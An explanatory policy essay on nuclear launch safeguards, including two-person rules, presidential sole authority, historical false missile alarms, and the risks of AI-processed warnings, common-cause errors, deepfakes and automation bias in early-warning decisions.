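Land-based missiles have the most elaborate version of the rule. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require two certified officers on duty in each underground launch centre. One may sleep, but both must be awake if, for example, the container with the authentication codes is open, the blast door is unsecured, or almost anyone else is in the room. A few senior commanders may visit while one officer sleeps, but only if they have never had access to studies of how someone might launch a missile without authority.

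Both officers must authenticate an order before the crew sends a launch command. They then turn separate keys at the same time. The keys are too far apart for one person to turn both, according to *Two-man rule* on the reference site The President and the Bomb.

A prompt launch requires commands from two launch centres, not just two officers in one. Knight-Boyle describes a voting system in which five centres, with two officers each, control a squadron of 50 missiles. If only one centre sends the command, a timer of at least 30 minutes starts, which gives the others time to notice and block the launch. At least two centres must be able to monitor and block each missile. If only one can, that centre's launch panel normally holds the code for blocking a launch but no code for ordering one. The Air Force may restore the launch codes when readiness rises, but it then puts two full crews on duty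 at that centre, and both must authenticate an order.

The voting system also prevents a few crews from blocking a launch by refusing to take part. Because two votes out of five are enough, six of the ten officers could decline and the missiles would still launch. Since one crew also cannot easily start a launch alone, the system serves both halves of the always/never requirement.

On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer open the safe that holds the fire-control key, and launching reportedly takes four officers. Some submarine crews were technically able to launch after losing contact with their commanders until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded locks to the missiles.

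U.S. Air Force (2001) safety rules apply the two-person rule to nuclear-armed planes, and ground crews check seals before and after working near them. Bombers carry more than one person, but a single-seat fighter has no second person to watch the pilot. The Air Force therefore relies more on screening for these pilots and bars those with interim certificates from flying a single-seat fighter with nuclear weapons aboard. Even in an emergency, no crew may use a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

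### What the rule was built to stop

The two-person rule guards against a rogue technician who might sabotage a weapon or try to launch it, an honest one who might follow the wrong procedure, and a blackmailer who might force either to act. In each case a second person can notice and intervene, and the blackmailer has to coerce both people. The rule works less well if both people are in the plot or have learned the same wrong procedure, so U.S. Air Force doctrine lists it alongside other safeguards, such as electronic locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code.

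All these safeguards help to establish that an act follows a valid order or procedure, but not that the order rests on true information. The 2020 Air Force instruction makes this limit explicit by directing designers to treat targeting data from national command channels as "valid upon receipt" and to protect them from then on. This makes sense as a defence against tampering, but if an AI system had put a hospital on the target list by mistake, the same precautions would protect the incorrect data too.

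Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training for a missile crew, ran into this limit in 1973 when he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know. It took him off the course and later discharged him.

Hering's question about the president's sanity could also be asked about the evidence. A sane president might order an attack because a satellite had registered sunlight as missiles, and the order would reach the crew with the same valid codes. Officers in a bunker have almost no context for judging it. In testimony that Knight-Boyle cites, the political scientist Peter Feaver told the Senate that crews presume orders from above to be legal.

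The "always" half of the always/never requirement favours the Air Force's answer, and a crew with partial information could refuse a justified order. In *NC3 Decision Making*, the historian of science Wellerstein (2019) grants that most people would not want the officer in the silo to make this judgment. But he thinks the case leaves open who should make it instead, a question the Air Force never had to answer in public.

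### The false alert in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency told residents by phone, radio and television that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The press first reported that an employee had pushed the wrong button. The Federal Communications Commission, which oversees the US public alert system, investigated and found a different cause.

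A supervisor had started an unannounced drill during a shift change. The recorded message included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "This is not a drill". One officer later said that he had heard only that sentence and believed the attack was real. He selected the live alert and clicked yes at the confirmation prompt, and nobody else had to approve it.

The military had detected no missile, but the agency took 18 minutes to correct the alert by email and 38 minutes by text message. It had no message ready for withdrawing a false alert. Afterwards it prepared one and adopted a two-person rule, under which two officers must approve every alert and every test.

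That rule would probably have prevented the mistake, because other officers in the room had heard the word "exercise" and understood it was a drill. The software's question didn't provide the same check because it went to the person who already believed the attack was real. If the recording had left out the word "exercise", a second officer might have believed it too, and both would have signed.

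A check that requires two people to start something dangerous need not require two to stop it, which matters when a correction takes as long as it did here. When only one missile launch centre has sent a launch command, one other centre can block it. A warning agency could likewise let any one officer withdraw an alert once the military has confirmed that there is no missile.

### How the president came to decide alone

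The president's sole authority began as a restraint on the military. The secretary of war and the Army chief of staff approved the July 1945 directive to drop atomic bombs on Japan, and Knight-Boyle finds little sign that President Truman was involved. On 10 August, the day after the second bombing, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his explicit permission.

In the 1950s presidents began to delegate this power because they feared that an attack might cut them off from their forces. In 1959 President Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons in response to a major attack if they could not reach him in time. Until 1968, standing orders also called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, whichever country was responsible. President Johnson revised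 those orders on the unanimous advice of his advisers. The last formal grant of advance authority apparently ended in 1992.

Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications also made the change possible. The United States has already changed who may order nuclear use, and gave up some speed to do it, which weakens the claim that today's arrangement is the only workable one.

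Military law requires officers to refuse an unlawful order, but it also punishes them for refusing a lawful one. The senior officers at the Pentagon command centre and the head of Strategic Command are best placed to tell the difference because they can see the warning data. Kehler said that if the president had called without any crisis under way, he would first have asked his own operations centre what was happening, then told the president that he needed more information.

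Such questions work best when there is no deadline. If missiles appeared to be on their way, the officers would have minutes, and the warning would seem to explain the order. Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Chiefs' staff, thinks a president is very unlikely to order an attack out of the blue. He sees much less protection against a president who behaves erratically during a war.

Senior officials have sometimes tried to add an informal check. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told officers to come to him or Henry Kissinger if President Nixon ordered a nuclear launch. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave officers a similar instruction near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had legal authority to stop an order, and officers had no duty to wait for their approval. Wellerstein asks why people who find these informal checks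 reassuring would not make them formal.

### Proposals for a second voice

Members of Congress and outside experts have proposed several ways to do so. The table draws on descriptions by Wellerstein and Knight-Boyle. The delays are rough estimates and depend on how many people officials must find and how much those people must examine.

| Proposal | Who must agree or certify | When it applies | Likely delay |
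|---|---|---|---|
| Dellums bill, 1972 | Congress | First use of nuclear weapons | Days or longer |
| Stone, 1975 | A majority of about 14 congressional leaders | First use | Hours |
| Markey–Lieu bill, 2017 and 2025 | Congress; the 2017 version required a declaration of war that expressly authorised the strike | First use | Days or longer |
| Betts and Waxman, 2017 | The defence secretary certifies that the order is valid, and the attorney general that it is legal; either may use a deputy | Except "under conditions of enemy attack" | Minutes, or hours if the law is in doubt |
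| Gronlund, Wright and Fetter | Whoever is first and second in line for the presidency, usually the vice president and the House Speaker | Any use, unless officials cannot reach them in time | Minutes |
| Peters bill, 2025 | The defence secretary certifies to Congress that the order is valid and legal | First strike | Minutes to hours |

These proposals address different failures. The congressional bills would stop a president from starting a nuclear war without the country's consent. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, were more concerned about orders that are unlawful or do not really come from the president. Only the plan by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, also covers launches in response to an attack.

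### Objections and replies

Supporters of sole authority argue first that a leader with less than ten minutes to decide cannot wait for Congress, or perhaps even for one official who is on a plane. This argument is weak against proposals that cover only first use, because a president considering nuclear use in a regional war usually has hours or days. According to Kehler, the command centre would probably use some of that time to bring in advisers anyway.

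Deterrence raises a harder problem. Knight-Boyle warns that an enemy might kill the second official, or gamble that the two would disagree, and that the country could then be unable to respond. Gronlund, Wright and Fetter would partly solve this by returning the decision to the president if the other officials cannot be reached, but their plan does not resolve a disagreement. Wellerstein adds that existing codes and two-person rules also complicate a launch. Commanders resisted some of them for that reason, yet the United States still relies on its deterrent.

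The constitutional objection is that the president is commander-in-chief, so an unelected cabinet member should not have a veto over military orders. The objection is serious in wartime, when the president's authority to direct the forces is strongest. Wellerstein thinks the law is less settled than people assume. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to declare war, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 covers who holds the weapons but not who may order their use. Betts and Waxman's version is also narrower than a general veto, because the two officials would certify facts about the order but not judge whether it was wise.

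Requiring Congress to approve first use fits the constitutional division of war powers best, but it has practical problems. Wellerstein doubts that any backer of such bills expects Congress ever to consent, so he regards them as disguised pledges never to use nuclear weapons first. Asking Congress for approval could itself set off a crisis. Congress also would not always be the cautious party, since its members have often been more eager for war than the president.

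Certification by the cabinet would be quicker, but the president appoints the defence secretary and the attorney general and could dismiss either for refusing. The president cannot dismiss the vice president or the Speaker, which is a strong point in favour of the succession plan. But the Speaker is a legislator and may belong to the opposing party, so a court might object to giving the Speaker a share of military command. Both the vice president and the Speaker would also need a briefing before they could say anything useful.

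Knight-Boyle concludes that nobody has yet found an alternative to sole authority with acceptable drawbacks, and that it may be the best available arrangement as long as nuclear weapons exist. Wellerstein considers sole authority dangerous whoever the president is. Knight-Boyle's argument is persuasive for responding to a surprise attack, but much less so for first use, where a short delay would do little harm and the main obstacles to requiring a second person are legal and political. No president has an obvious reason to give up the power, and Congress has passed none of the bills.

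### Group decisions in other nuclear states

Several other states reportedly require more than one person to agree. The table gives the arrangements as Wellerstein understood them in 2019, and most of the evidence is indirect.

| State | Who must agree | Doubt or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Two of three: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff | The president may always have to be one of them |
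| France | The president and the head of the president's military staff, who each hold half of the codes | It is unclear whether the officer can also start an order |
| China | The heads of two committees | The same person headed both |
| Israel | The prime minister and the defence minister | If one person holds both posts, another minister takes the second role |
| Britain | The prime minister | The military is meant to have no discretion |
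| India and Pakistan | The prime minister, as head of a council or authority | The role of the other members is unclear |
| North Korea | Unknown | |

The Russian entry conflicts with the account by Saltini and colleagues, who describe a single decision-maker at the top. Both could be right if a second official must confirm an order but in practice always does. Outsiders cannot settle this, because no government has shown what happens when the second person refuses.

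These arrangements weaken the argument that shared authority must destroy deterrence. If the reports are accurate, Russia, France and Israel all accept the risk that a second person will be missing or unwilling. Russia reduces that risk by having a third official who can supply the other vote. In China, the check can disappear without any change in the rules, because one person can provide both required signatures. The reported Israeli practice of bringing in another minister avoids this problem.

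### When both people have read the same briefing

Suppose that, in the earlier example of twelve reported missiles, the defence secretary must agree with the president. The software has discarded readings that point to a much smaller launch, and both leaders hear the same summary over the same line. The secretary can confirm that the president gave the order and seems to understand it, and can also argue for waiting, which is not among the three listed options. These checks help protect against an impulsive order or a faked voice on the line.

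The secretary, however, adds almost nothing to the check on whether the missiles exist, because both people depend on the same AI-supplied information. If it is wrong, they will probably both be wrong. Engineers call this a common-cause error, meaning one fault that makes two supposedly separate checks fail. A later section works out how much the two people's agreement is worth in that case. Two signatures could even do harm if officials further down the chain took them to mean that two people had examined the evidence.

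A legal certificate has the same weakness. Weaver says, for example, that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians and saving 170 million Americans could count as proportionate, but only if planners demonstrate to the lawyer that it would have that effect. If an AI model produced both numbers and the attorney general had no other source for them, the strike could be unlawful on the true facts even if the legal reasoning were flawless.

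The exemptions for an enemy attack are a more serious problem. Betts and Waxman drop their requirement when the country is under attack, and the congressional bills cover only first use. In the minutes before impact, the decision about whether an attack is under way rests on the warning system. A false warning could therefore remove the second-person check when the president most needed someone to question the warning. Narrowing the exemption to attacks that have already caused a nuclear explosion would close this gap. But a launch on warning would then need a second person's consent, and the deterrence objection would apply fully.

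A second person could do more in a slow crisis. Suppose the president is considering a first strike after receiving an AI-written assessment that a rival is about to attack. A defence secretary with two days could have staff check the original images and intercepts and find out which sentences came from a language model. None of the proposals, as Wellerstein and Knight-Boyle describe them, requires such checks. They specify whose consent the president needs, but little about what that person must have seen.

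The Air Force requires the second person on a weapons crew to be able to detect a wrong act. A second official who knows only what was in the president's briefing would not meet that standard, because he or she could not detect an error in it. The rules for weapons crews also ban pairing two people with interim certificates, since two people with the same weakness make a poor check. Before some electronic launch tests, the U.S. Air Force sends two people who did not prepare the silo into it to verify physically that the first team disconnected the ignition cable. A comparable rule for presidential decisions would give the second official a direct line to the warning crew, access to the readings that the software discarded, and regular practice in using both.

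## Checking whether an attack warning is real

A second official with a direct line to the warning crew can learn only what the crew has established. US doctrine, which Shanahan quotes, calls for warning that is "unambiguous, reliable, accurate, timely", but many warnings are ambiguous when they arrive. To resolve them, crews and commanders check that the equipment works, look for the same missiles with a physically different sensor, and consider whether the size and pattern of the launch make sense and whether the political situation would explain an attack.

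### The checks in order

The crew checks the equipment first because a false reading can come from a sensor, the computers that process its data, or the links that carry the result. The crew has to find out where the reading first appeared and confirm that the other sensors are working, since a broken radar can look the same on a screen as a working one that detects nothing.

The next check is dual phenomenology, which means using two kinds of sensors that detect different physical signs of an attack. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, calls this a "fundamental and critical" feature of the design. Satellites detect the heat of a burning engine and radars track a solid object, so something that causes a false alarm in one should not cause one in the other. Sunlight reflected from clouds can resemble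 an engine's heat, but a radar will not track it. In 1960 a radar in Greenland reported an attack after picking up echoes from the moon, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), a collection of declassified documents. Those echoes would not have triggered a launch warning from an infrared satellite.

The second report takes time to arrive. Hart and Goldwater expected coastal radars to detect submarine missiles within minutes of launch, and northern radars to detect land-based missiles several minutes later. The lack of a report from a radar is not evidence of a false alarm until the missiles could have come into its view.

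Even two correct reports establish only that missiles are flying. On 15 March 1980 a Soviet submarine crew fired four missiles near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Early tracking gives a range of possible impact points, which warning officers call a threat fan. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a White House memo, reported that the fan for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A second sensor would only have confirmed that the missiles were real, when officers needed to know where the missiles were going.

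The size and pattern of an apparent attack can help officers judge whether the warning is real. They expect a surprise attack to involve many missiles, launched in a sequence that makes military sense. But this check depends on assumptions about how an enemy would attack, and the enemy may know them. A small strike meant to blind the command posts could look like a malfunction.

Political context is the broadest check and the hardest to complete in minutes. It includes simple facts, such as whether a country has announced a rocket test, and judgments about why its leaders would attack today. This is the check where people have the greatest advantage over software, but also where they are easiest to mislead.

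### Six false alarms

US records give precise timings for the 1979 and 1980 alarms, but accounts of the 1983 Soviet alarm and the 1995 Russian one rest more on later recollections.

| Date | Cause | What exposed the error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Test data in NORAD's live computer | Working satellites and radars detected no missiles | Anomalies noticed within 1 minute; judged false in under 6 |
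| 28 May 1980 | Faulty computer component | The display was too brief and odd to believe | 6 seconds |
| 3 June 1980 | Same component | No sensor detections; command posts saw different numbers | Judged false within minutes; conference ended after 32 |
| 6 June 1980 | Same component | Again no sensor detections | Judged false within minutes; bomber alert ended after 17 |
| 26 September 1983 | Sunlight reflected from clouds | Too few missiles; a new and unproven system | About 5 minutes |
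| 25 January 1995 | Norwegian research rocket | Its path led away from Russia | Under 10 minutes, by later accounts |

In November 1979, NORAD's missile warning display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way because a simulated attack had got into the system. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false. In a memo to President Carter included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained that sensor data also went directly to the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, the bomber and missile force. Officers there saw within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Ten fighters still took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though he was not aboard.

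NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. Afterwards the Air Force installed a $16 million test centre away from the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

The 1980 alarms came from NORAD's outgoing messages. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message formatted like a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip began changing some of the zeros to twos. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles and then 200, and the command told bomber crews to start their engines. Brown explained in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that NORAD's own screens received their data by a different route and never showed the false numbers. When Strategic Air Command telephoned, NORAD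 could therefore say it had no sign of a launch.

Engineers installed a program to catch the error, but it failed when the error recurred three days later. The lasting repairs were simple. NORAD gave its test messages a different format, added a screen showing what it was sending, and put error-checking codes in the messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

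Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that during one of these alarms an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. The aide called off the alarm one minute before Brzezinski meant to phone the president. Gates dates this to November 1979, but the hour and the figure of 2,200 fit the June 1980 alarm at least as well.

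Brown told Carter after the first alarm that the system "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". The officers did override the mistake, using both good judgment and sensor data that had not passed through the faulty computer. An equally sensible officer with only NORAD's 1979 display would have seen a mass attack and nothing to contradict it.

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer in 1983, had less information. His satellite warning system reported five American missiles at what *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz) describes as its highest confidence level. Petrov later told the Washington Post that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles (Gulf News, *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*). He also knew that the system was new (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*). Accounts differ on whether he reported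 a malfunction or made no report, but they agree that he did not report an attack.

Depp and Scharre (2024) add in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that Soviet radars had not picked up the missiles. If Petrov decided after five minutes, this was weak evidence of a false alarm, because missiles from the United States would probably not yet have been in radar range. He relied mainly on the number of missiles and his distrust of the system, which were reasonable grounds but could not have ruled out a small attack.

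In 1995 Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising off Norway and could not rule out a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on before further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It carried instruments to study the northern lights. The radar was working, but Norway's advance notice of the launch had reached the Russian government and not the radar crews.

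### How often crews had to decide

Warning officers dealt with most doubtful signals in a "missile display conference", a call between the duty officers at the four main command posts. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs joined a "threat assessment conference". A "missile attack conference" would also have included the president.

| Conferences | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
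|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

The counts come from Hart and Goldwater, except for a threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980, which GAO adds. The thousands of routine conferences dealt with events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, including changes to the sensors themselves, though writers sometimes present them as false alarms. The 147 conferences on possible threats are a better measure of false alarms. On average, crews had to decide about twice a week whether something might be an attack on North America, and they nearly always did so without calling senior officers.

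One of the few cases that went further was a radar report of a submarine-launched missile off Oregon on 3 October 1979. The object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. William Odom, then a White House military aide, took the call at four in the morning and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

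Officials knew much less about errors inside the computers. NORAD spokesmen guessed that these errors produced false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980. In 1985 GAO found that false events "have not stopped", despite the repairs. It also noted that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts did not process data identically, which could cause confusion in an attack. In 1980, however, a difference between screens had helped to expose the fault, so making every screen match would remove a way to detect errors as well as a source of confusion.

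### What two agreeing reports are worth

A short calculation with simple, invented numbers shows why separate routes matter so much. Suppose the chance that an attack begins in any given hour is one in a million. Each of two sensors detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false report in one hour out of 10,000, or a little less than once a year.

In 100 million such hours, there would be 100 real attacks, and a single sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false reports. Of the roughly 10,100 reports, 99 would be true, so one report means an attack is about 1 per cent likely. The sensor is very accurate, but attacks are so rare that false reports far outnumber true ones.

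If the two sensors are independent, both report 98 of the 100 attacks, and both give a false report in the same hour only once in 100 million hours (10,000 times 10,000). Of these 99 joint reports, 98 are real, so a warning from both sensors is about 99 per cent likely to be real.

Suppose next that both sensors send their data through the same fusion software, and that a fault in it makes both appear to report an attack in one hour out of 100,000, or about once in 11 years. Over 100 million hours, this common-cause error adds 1,000 false double reports to the one produced by coincidence. Only 98 of about 1,100 double reports are now real, so the chance that a double report means an attack falls to about 9 per cent.

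An attack is more likely during a crisis, even before any sensor reports one. If the chance in any hour rises to one in a thousand, the 100 million hours contain 100,000 attacks, and both sensors report about 98,000 of them. The faulty software still produces about 1,000 false double reports, so the chance that a double report is real is back to about 99 per cent.

| Evidence | Real attacks reported | False reports | Chance of an attack |
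|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors, shared faulty software | 98 | 1,001 | 9% |
| The same faulty pair in a crisis | 98,010 | 1,000 | 99% |

The software is no more accurate in the crisis than before. The higher figure comes entirely from the belief that an attack was already likely. A chance of one in a thousand every hour amounts to expecting an attack within about six weeks. If that belief came from a mistaken intelligence assessment, the true chance that the warning is real could still be 9 per cent. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, similarly argued that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have had more dangerous results during a confrontation or a Soviet missile test.

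Rounding also hides how much protection the shared fault removes. In the same crisis, about one double report in 98,000 would be false if the sensors were independent, compared with one in 100 when they share the faulty software.

The absence of a report from a second sensor is also useful, if that sensor is working and should have detected the missiles by then. In peacetime, it lowers the chance of an attack from 1 per cent after the first report to about 0.01 per cent. In the crisis, it lowers the chance from about 91 per cent to 9 per cent, which a president might still find frightening.

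At least one route from each sensor to the officer should bypass the fusion software, and the officer should count the software's combined output as one report, however many sensors feed it. Better sensors cannot make up for a shared fault. If each sensor gave false reports a tenth as often, the figure for the pair with the faulty software would still be about 9 per cent, because the software causes nearly all the cases in which both sensors report falsely.

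The display should also show sensor evidence separately from political context. The Defense Innovation Unit's planned system would merge sensor data with intelligence reports. If news of a crisis has already raised the software's confidence score, an officer who then takes the crisis into account will count it twice.

Experience alone can't show that a shared fault is rare enough. To be 95 per cent sure that it happens less than once in 100,000 hours, an evaluator would need about 300,000 hours (34 years) without one. Engineers therefore have to find such faults by tracing what the two routes share and by injecting errors.

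This calculation is simplified. False reports cluster when the sun is low or equipment is new, and nobody knows the true chance of an attack. Other inputs would change the percentages, but a fault that affects both reports would still limit how much their agreement can prove.

### Where AI would make warnings more accurate

Agahi writes that AI could help check a warning by reducing false missile tracks, comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and spotting sensor readings that suggest a malfunction.

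Satellites were already comparing signatures in 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater. They explain that a system sensitive enough to catch every launch also reacts to natural heat sources, so making it less sensitive would reduce false alarms but also miss missiles. Machine learning could improve on this trade-off if it found differences between launches and natural heat sources that older methods overlook. The crew would then have fewer doubtful cases and more time for each.

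The historical alarms suggest how much AI might help. Software that was better at recognizing reflected sunlight could have prevented the 1983 alarm, if its training data had included similar reflections. A malfunction detector might have caught the random twos in 1980, but so did ordinary error-checking codes. The 1995 crews needed a message from their own government.

According to Brown's memo, the test data in the 1979 case had entered NORAD's computer, while the direct sensor routes showed nothing. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have accepted the test attack as real, because a realistic test supplies everything that the sensors would report in an attack. An AI system that read only NORAD's processed data would have accepted the test as real, but one that also read the direct routes could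 have detected the contradiction. The argument would hold fully for a test or cyberattack that put false data into every route.

Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should require two independent AI systems, trained on different data with different algorithms, much as dual phenomenology requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. A second system would protect against an error peculiar to the first, but not against false input that reached both. The systems would also be hard to make independent, because both would have to learn from a small number of missile tests. Requiring two algorithms would therefore be useful alongside the two-sensor rule, but a poor substitute for it.

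### What the software cannot learn from past launches

Nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have no real example on which to train a detection system. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, a Foreign Affairs article, Dumbacher (2025) expects that they would have to use missile tests, space-tracking data and artificial examples instead. The artificial attacks would reflect what their designers think an attack looks like, so good results on them would show only that the software had learned the designers' theory. The size-and-pattern check has the same weakness.

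Military behaviour also changes in a crisis. Forces disperse, exercises grow, and commanders may move or jam equipment that normally stays still. An error rate measured in peacetime may therefore not apply when leaders most need it. Messmer regards this difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to safe use. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) also found that false alarms are more common early in a warning system's life, and software that updates continuously may never leave that early period.

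An adversary can also try to cause the errors. It might use decoys that resemble missiles, or disguise real missiles as something the software has learned to discard. A low rate of false alarms from natural causes is weak evidence of how the system will perform against an opponent who has studied it.

Finally, sensors do not detect intent. Depp and Scharre give the example of an algorithm trained to recognise a missile being fuelled. The label "fueling" describes what the algorithm detected and may prompt an analyst to look for more evidence. The label "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion that could be wrong, because the missile might be taking part in an exercise. The wording matters more because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

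Dumbacher would keep AI out of early warning entirely and only partly automate the confirmation of launches. On accuracy alone, that is stricter than the evidence requires for a tool that flags a suspect sensor and leaves all the data in place. Her case is much stronger against software that discards data or merges two sensors' readings into one answer. Suppose one AI filter cut each sensor's false reports to one in 100,000 hours, but falsified both sensors' reports together just as often. A single report would then make an attack about 9 per cent likely, and a second would not raise that probability.

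### Fabricated video and audio of leaders

AI also makes it easy to fake evidence that doesn't come from sensors, for example with deepfakes, which are convincing but fabricated or altered videos, images or recordings. Dumbacher notes that officials trying to verify an attack may look at foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and news reports as well as classified data. A deepfake could lead them to mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or Chinese exercises for a strike on an ally. It could also reach the president, who has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, directly by phone.

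She cites a fake video from 2022 in which President Zelensky told Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and one from 2023 that made people believe President Putin had announced full mobilisation. *Residents Horrified as Hackers Seize Control of Emergency Alert System* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which unknown hackers broadcast false warnings of nuclear attack to people in Russia and Ukraine. These were public alerts, not military warnings, but an analyst looking for confirmation online could have found genuine posts from frightened residents, all caused by the same false message.

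A video cannot make a satellite detect heat or a radar track a missile, so a deepfake alone should fail the first two checks. It could still make a false warning more believable by changing the political context. In the calculation above, a fake declaration of war that increased the supposed chance of an attack from one in a million to one in a thousand would raise the faulty pair's 9 per cent to 99 per cent. Either the software fault or the fake could be harmless without the other. The fake would not have to go undetected for long, because a correction after an hour is too late for a decision made in ten minutes.

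In a slower crisis, a deepfake could persuade a leader to strike first, even without any sensor report. Officials would have time to trace the recording, but they might not do it unless required to. Dumbacher suggests that the law could require a period for intelligence staff to validate the information before a first strike. She also wants participants in national security conference calls to consider only verified, unaltered data, and wants intelligence agencies to record where AI-derived information came from. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, already discloses when a report's content is machine-generated.

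*Pyrite or Panic?* (Wilde, 2025) puts more weight on institutions than on digital detection tools. This is more practical for a warning centre, because software that detects fakes has to keep up with software that makes them, whereas an officer can always ask who obtained a recording and whether a second source confirms it. A simple rule would let unverified footage prompt questions but never count as confirmation of an attack. The same should apply to reassuring footage, since an attacker could fake a leader's promise of peace.

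### Questions before passing on a warning

An officer who receives an AI-processed warning should be able to answer these questions:

1. Which sensors detected the missiles, and are these live readings and not test data?
2. Which other sensors should have detected them by now? Are those sensors working, and have they detected anything?
3. Did the reports arrive by separate routes, or did one program process them all?
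4. What did the software discard or merge, and do the original readings support its result?
5. Do the number of missiles, their launch points and their paths make sense, and do other command posts see the same?
6. Which parts of the warning are detections, and which are the software's conclusions?
7. What is the confidence score based on, and does it already include the political situation?
8. Has any country announced a missile test, an exercise or a space launch that fits?
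9. Which reasons for expecting an attack come from verified sources, and which from unverified footage or AI-written reports?

An officer who cannot answer all of these questions should still pass the warning on at once and say which answers are missing, because waiting would use up time that commanders may need. In the earlier example of twelve missiles, the crew could not have answered the fourth question because its screen hid the discarded readings. The president should then have been told that the software had identified twelve missiles and that nobody had yet been able to check the number.

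## Getting independent judgment from people who read the same AI output

Common-cause error affects people as well as sensors, as when the president and the defence secretary hear the same briefing. A second person's agreement is worth less the more often the two people make the same mistakes.

### What a second officer adds

Suppose that two officers each miss a false AI assessment 20 per cent of the time, and that either one can stop it by noticing. If their errors are independent, both miss it 4 per cent of the time (20 per cent of 20 per cent). This rises to 12 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means that one officer's miss does not make the other's more likely and 1 means that they always miss the same assessments.

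The formula for the chance that both miss is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

where p is each officer's chance of a miss and r is the correlation. The first part is the result for independent errors. In the second part, p(1 − p) is the variance of an event with probability p, and multiplying it by r gives the extra chance that both officers miss the same assessment. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the sum is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 0.12.

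| Each officer misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 19.5% |

The officers' errors can be correlated even if the officers do not influence each other. Suppose four out of five false assessments have a flaw on the screen that every officer notices, and the fifth has none. Both officers then miss the same 20 per cent. Reading the screen more carefully would not catch these, but checking a different source of data might.

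In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guards at nuclear sites, Scott Sagan argued that added safeguards can make people less careful. A guard may relax because a colleague is watching, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. The last row of the table illustrates this with two officers. If having a partner made each officer miss 30 per cent of false assessments instead of 20, the pair would miss almost as many as one careful officer alone.

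If both officers had to object to stop the process, a false assessment would get through whenever either of them missed it. If each officer missed 20 per cent of false assessments and the correlation between their misses was 0.5, that would happen 28 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a single officer.

### Experiments with one and two people

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call a commission error, or to miss what the machine failed to report, which they call an omission error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that this bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system, even with a human in the loop.

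The psychologist Skitka measured both kinds of error in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, tracking a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

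The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the gauges or the map contradicted. On average, students followed 3.92 of them, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always right and the aid was not. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent.

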